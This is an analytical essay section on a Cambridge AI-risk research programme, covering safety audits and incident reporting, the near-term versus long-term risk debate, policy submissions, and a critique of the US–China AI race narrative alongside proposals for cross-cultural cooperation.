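| Has anything gone wrong since release? | Bounties and incident reports | People who misuse the model will not report it |

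Even with all this evidence, the outsider would know only that the developer ran the tests it described and that skilled people failed to get dangerous help from the model. That is much more than a promise, but it doesn't prove that the model is harmless. Test quality is a separate problem, because even an honest report of a weak test is weak evidence. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

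By 2026 several of the mechanisms had become part of the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, which come closest to the proposed audit trails, do not apply yet.

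Companies have adopted other mechanisms voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards to people who find ways around their models' safeguards, and Nvidia now builds enclave-like protection into its main AI chips. Outside audits have made less progress. The European Commission can run its own evaluations, but developers still run most tests themselves and decide how much access to give independent testers. The mechanisms that would most reduce outsiders' reliance on developers' own claims are therefore among the least developed.

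### Present harms and future catastrophes

Audits and incident reports are as useful against biased lending software as against AI that helps people make weapons. This overlap supports a position the programme's director has held for years. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) objected to dividing the field into one camp working on immediate problems, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and another working on less certain dangers, such as superhuman AI. They thought the second camp should care about today's research directions, policies and collaborations because these could strongly affect what happens later, and that the first camp could use the second's forecasting and contingency planning.

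Colleagues developed the argument in two papers. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Whittlestone and Carina Prunkl found that researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently and that the labels did not capture the real differences in priorities. Facial recognition, for instance, is a present-day technology, but a government that used it to crush all opposition might stay in power for generations. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. For example, two people could back the same law requiring incident reports, one because of wrongful arrests and the other because of possible human extinction.

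Critics object that attention to catastrophe takes resources away from addressing the harm AI is already doing. Baum (2016) wrote that many AI researchers had reacted badly to warnings about superintelligence, and quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The suspicion grew when technology executives began to give such warnings themselves. A panel discussion listed in the AI Now Institute's *The AI apocalypse* took up this complaint.

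The title of Price and Connelly's reply, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023), states their position. Huw Price is not a neutral party, since he co-founded CSER and was CFI's academic director. The phrase "as well" also leaves out the difficulty that researchers and ministers have limited time. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh show that near-term and long-term risks are connected, but not that work on one never reduces work on the other. An audit law can address both, but a study of how AI might escape human control does little for someone denied a benefit by faulty software.

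The objection is weaker when applied to money, since a donor such as Tallinn, who gives because he fears catastrophe, might not have paid for research on bias instead. It has also weakened with time, because part of the case in 2016 was that existing AI was nowhere near superintelligent. In late 2026, AI proves famous mathematical conjectures, and the companies that build it warn of existential risk. Mittelstadt and Wachter responded to those warnings in *AI's existential crisis* (2026), arguing that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth, a position one can accept without believing the warnings.

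In their Covid-19 articles, the Cambridge researchers, whose interests include human extinction, addressed an emergency that was already affecting people. Whittlestone discussed the article she wrote with Tzachor in an MIT Technology Review interview that AI:FAR says was widely shared.

The pandemic work is only a partial answer to the critics. A pandemic is itself a global catastrophe, and CSER already studied pandemics, so the subject was much closer to its usual interests than biased hiring software would have been. The programme has since narrowed its focus to powerful general-purpose AI, roughly as the critics would have predicted. The pandemic work shows that researchers can move between the two kinds of problem, but not that they will keep working on both.

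In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh published an article on what could cause human extinction and how likely it is. He discusses it in the podcast episode *Human extinction*, which covers misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The Irish Times' September 2026 podcast episode *AI could kill us all say whistleblowers* is tagged with Cambridge University but not his name, so it is unclear whether he spoke in it.

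### Advice to governments

The programme's researchers have also taken their ideas to public bodies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists eight submissions from 2019 to 2021, some of them written with people from other institutions:

| Year | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | International AI governance |
| 2019 | European Commission's expert group on AI | Trustworthy and robust AI |
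| 2019 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | AI standards |
| 2019 | UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Harms of online targeting |
| 2019 | UK Committee on Standards in Public Life | Why value judgements should not be automated |
| 2020 | European Commission | Its white paper on AI |
| 2020 | House of Commons Defence Committee | Defence procurement and industry |
| 2021 | House of Lords committee on risk planning | Risk assessment and planning |

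The list is slight evidence that the group cares about current dangers as well as distant ones, since online targeting and automated decisions in public services were already affecting people in 2019. The advice to the Commission's expert group drew on the malicious-use report, so some of the earlier research reached officials in a form meant for them.

The UN proposal, by Luke Kemp, Belfield, Maas, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, received the most visible recognition. The organisers of a UN town hall meeting on AI governance chose it as one of six proposals to be presented, out of 108, and Belfield gave the presentation. The selection shows that the organisers thought the proposal worth hearing, but not that a government or UN body acted on it.

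None of the eight entries mentions a decision that the advice changed, and such an effect would be hard to trace. In their 2020 response to the Commission's white paper, for example, the Cambridge researchers and their co-authors recommended testing and incident reports, and the AI Act later required both. But the Commission received more than 1,200 responses to its consultation, and both ideas were already familiar from aviation and computer security. Better evidence would be an official report that cites the submission for a recommendation, a draft that changed after officials had read it, or an official's account of what persuaded them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his two CFI colleagues on the AI Act's scientific panel now have a more direct route to influence, because the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

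## Its argument against an AI race with China and its case for cooperation

Opponents of rules for AI developers often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had written a paper on this kind of thinking, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), by November 2017, a few months after China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. They distinguished the dangers of talking about AI as a race from the dangers of an actual race. A real race gives developers a reason to skimp on safety and makes conflict more likely. Talk of a race can do some of the same damage before one begins, because a government that fears falling behind will hesitate to order a delay for testing.

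The "missile gap" is a historical parallel. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, but the belief that it was behind helped justify a large build-up.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which jointly won the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, without denying that countries were competing. A year later, in a set of slides titled *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted China's aim to build a "first-mover advantage" and noted that competition can drive innovation.

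### The argument of "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which became a book chapter in 2026, is about the race narrative: the claim that the United States and China are racing for AI supremacy and that the United States must win. The argument has four parts:

- In its strong form, the race narrative holds that both states want AGI because it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly.
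- The evidence does not show China's government pursuing AGI for this purpose. The existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.
- The narrative encourages people to cut corners on safety and to put AI into military use sooner.
- If enough people act on the narrative, they may bring about the race it describes.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh at length, explains how such an advantage might arise. AI takes over AI research, so progress accelerates and the leader pulls further ahead. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences until it can disable its rivals' forces with little loss to itself. It can then shut down their AI programmes and keep its lead.

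Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), by contrast, called the race a "convenient fiction", arguing that innovations spread too fast for a lead to matter. His view makes the argument against a race harder to defend, because a state that came to believe it could gain a lasting lead would have good reason to start racing for it.

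### What China's government wants

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, which would help the economy depend less on cheap exports. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026), the journalist Yi-Ling Liu pointed out that the government's main programme for this, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Liu added that the Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", and that China's top planning body had compared AI to electricity and the steam engine.

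Official wording is weak evidence because a government can choose its words to hide its plans. Outsiders can learn more from how computing power is used. A state-led AGI project would need a vast number of advanced chips, which Chinese companies are short of, and Liu found no concerted government effort to pool them.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Liu replies that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba would have been a fairer comparison. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. A company's ambition is still different from a government's, though the Chinese government has a good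 deal of power over the country's technology companies.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, also says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this as cautious, because exploring several paths commits the government to none of them. That seems right, but the line does put AGI in the country's main planning document. Amadori and colleagues mention two more signs of official interest, though neither is specific to AGI: a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States.

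Public evidence also cannot rule out a secret programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They noted that the two countries had not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for part of their judgement, so it is not wholly independent.

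The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody has shown that China's government is racing for AGI. "Fiction" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the race narrative is false. Ó hÉigeartaigh is more careful in his text than in his title, calling the narrative a fiction "in significant regards".

Many writers on strategy assume that there is a race. MINT Lab's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, found that the dominant approach was to take great-power competition as given and argue about how to manage it. The historian Niall Ferguson, for example, described two barely controlled races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Graylin took a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition is real but that the belief that the first country to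 reach AGI wins a permanent advantage needs closer examination. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race, since two states can compete hard over chips, exports and weapons without either of them making AGI the goal.

### Should democracies keep a lead?

Someone could accept all of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims about China and still want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies in democracies must have better models than China's, and that tighter controls on chip exports would help. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either accept liberal democracy in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military.

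Amodei's argument rests only on the premise that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI would be dangerous. The contents of the AI+ Initiative do not refute this, because the argument does not depend on what China's government wants today. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe.

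Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence. An American government that won the race might not use its lead to improve safety, and it might turn its new power against its own citizens. In games of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw preemptive attacks undo strong safety efforts.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is against the interests of even the likely winner. They accept that a state might be right to race if its opponent were certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and point out that a state can influence its opponent's choice through deterrence and cooperation.

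These arguments work better against an all-out race than against chip controls, because a country can refuse to sell its best chips and still offer to discuss safety. However, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, some American experts believe that export controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance.

The United States has not applied the controls consistently either. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) called this a sell-out of national security. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. If they are right, the race narrative influences policy less than its critics fear.

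### Does the story do harm?

People often use the race narrative to argue against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, advertisements quoted by Lawfare made a similar case for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

It is harder to show that these warnings changed the outcome. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, and California later passed a different safety law. The Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while executives were warning about China, but the war in Ukraine and rapid progress in AI could also explain the increase.

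The claim that the narrative may be self-fulfilling is the hardest to test. It is plausible that American officials who think China is racing restrict its chips and promise to dominate AI, and that Chinese officials respond by investing more and sharing less. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu about a meeting at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance.

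This is one remark reported second-hand, though it describes the effect that Ó hÉigeartaigh predicts. Evidence of growing Chinese interest in AGI fits both sides of the argument. Someone who believes there is a race would treat the new line in the Five-Year Plan as confirmation, while Ó hÉigeartaigh could treat it as a reaction to American talk of a race. Researchers would need to know why Chinese officials changed their minds to decide between these explanations, and that is seldom clear from public documents.

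### Who promoted the race narrative

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and their allies used the narrative between 2017 and 2025. It is a historical study, and Liu's article for Transformer draws on it heavily. The article follows the claim through advertisements, essays, lobbying documents and testimony to Congress, and compares it with what the speakers stood to gain. Its examples include:

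| Year | Speaker | Claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, as the New Yorker later reported | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on areas such as facial recognition would put America behind | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | America was not sufficiently prepared for China's progress | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
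| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a military contractor | America must win the "AI War" | A five-point government plan |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over China's | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

The idea of an AI race with China has been used to justify different policies over time. Under President Biden, it mainly served to justify keeping advanced chips from China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how a general worry about misuse of AI turned into a worry about China reaching AGI first, which fed into the export controls of October 2022. Under President Trump, officials used the race to argue for deregulation and for selling American technology as widely as possible. Nvidia said America would win by sharing its technology, while Anthropic said America would win by restricting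 chips.

People worried about catastrophe, as well as companies that wanted contracts, helped to spread the idea of a decisive race. Liu notes that Jason Matheny, one of the people WIRED linked to the 2022 controls, had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where several of AI:FAR's co-authors also worked.

A claim can serve its speaker's interests and still be true. A vaccine manufacturer profits from saying that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work very well. But the speaker's interest does affect how much weight their word deserves. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning should not change a listener's estimate of the danger, and the listener needs other evidence. The strongest reason to doubt Altman's "Manhattan Project" claim is that an American official later concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch",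 not that OpenAI wanted money.

The critics have interests too, though these do not refute their arguments either. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-chairs a programme at a conference in Shanghai, and people who want AI regulated have an interest in showing that regulation would not let China win. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two of the think tanks in the story, as Liu discloses. A paper hosted by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls the idea of an AI race deeply misleading, a conclusion that would suit a government hoping for looser chip controls.

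Kerry McInerney, co-chair of the Global Politics of AI project, offers another explanation of why the race story is persuasive. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, she argues that it is racialised in two ways. It draws on the myth of a "clash of civilisations", in which China and the West are separate and naturally opposed, so cooperation seems impossible. It also revives the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear of being overrun or controlled by China. McInerney recommends ways for politicians and journalists to avoid such language. Her argument is about how people describe the rivalry, so it would still apply if China were racing. It applies less well to critics who object specifically to the Communist Party's rule, though they can slip into talking about Chinese people in general.

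### The case for cooperation

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone had already proposed an alternative to the race in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), written with Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. The paper was a collaboration between researchers at Cambridge and at Chinese institutions including Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It concentrates on East Asia's relations with Europe and North America. In a summary on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the researchers warn that race narratives often accompany a belief that the differences between the regions' values cannot be resolved.

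According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the authors argue that misunderstanding and mistrust are often greater obstacles than real differences of principle. Language, distance and immigration rules make the misunderstandings harder to correct. Where principles differ, governments can still agree on practical matters without agreeing about every use of AI. For example, two governments with opposite views on free speech could both want to know when an AI system has nearly caused an accident at a power station. Stix and Maas's "incompletely theorized agreement" is based on the same idea.

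One objection is that some mistrust comes from understanding the other side well. China does censor its AI models, and American officials also worry about Chinese influence over international standards for facial recognition. Better translation will not settle those disputes, so the proposal holds up only where both sides want the same outcome, such as preventing accidents or keeping weapons from terrorists.

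They recommend publishing key documents in several languages, exchanging researchers and drawing up joint research agendas. These steps suit academics more than diplomats. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott called the paper "fairly remarkable" but found that few people outside academia had noticed it.

Cambridge's CFI collaborated on a series of workshops between 2019 and 2022, with particular support from Ó hÉigeartaigh and Huw Price. *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) lists speakers from outside China and the West, including from Malaysia, South Africa, Brazil and Russia. Ó hÉigeartaigh now co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan calling for global solidarity on AI and common technical standards.

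Politics has made such contacts harder. The United States has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind the 2020 paper, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations that Washington considers a security concern. Chinese institutions were also left out of the international network of government AI safety institutes. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support.

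American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Liu, the Wall Street Journal reported in spring 2026 that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

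The Internet Governance Project (2026) described a clash in American politics in June and July between the view that AI is dangerous enough to require global restraint and the view that America must accelerate to beat China. It noted that many of the leading figures wanted to believe both.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans failed. A treaty limiting superintelligence would need inspections that both states might refuse, and better algorithms could eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. Joint research requires less trust, and it raises the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first will know how to control it. The two states would still have to decide what to share, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.
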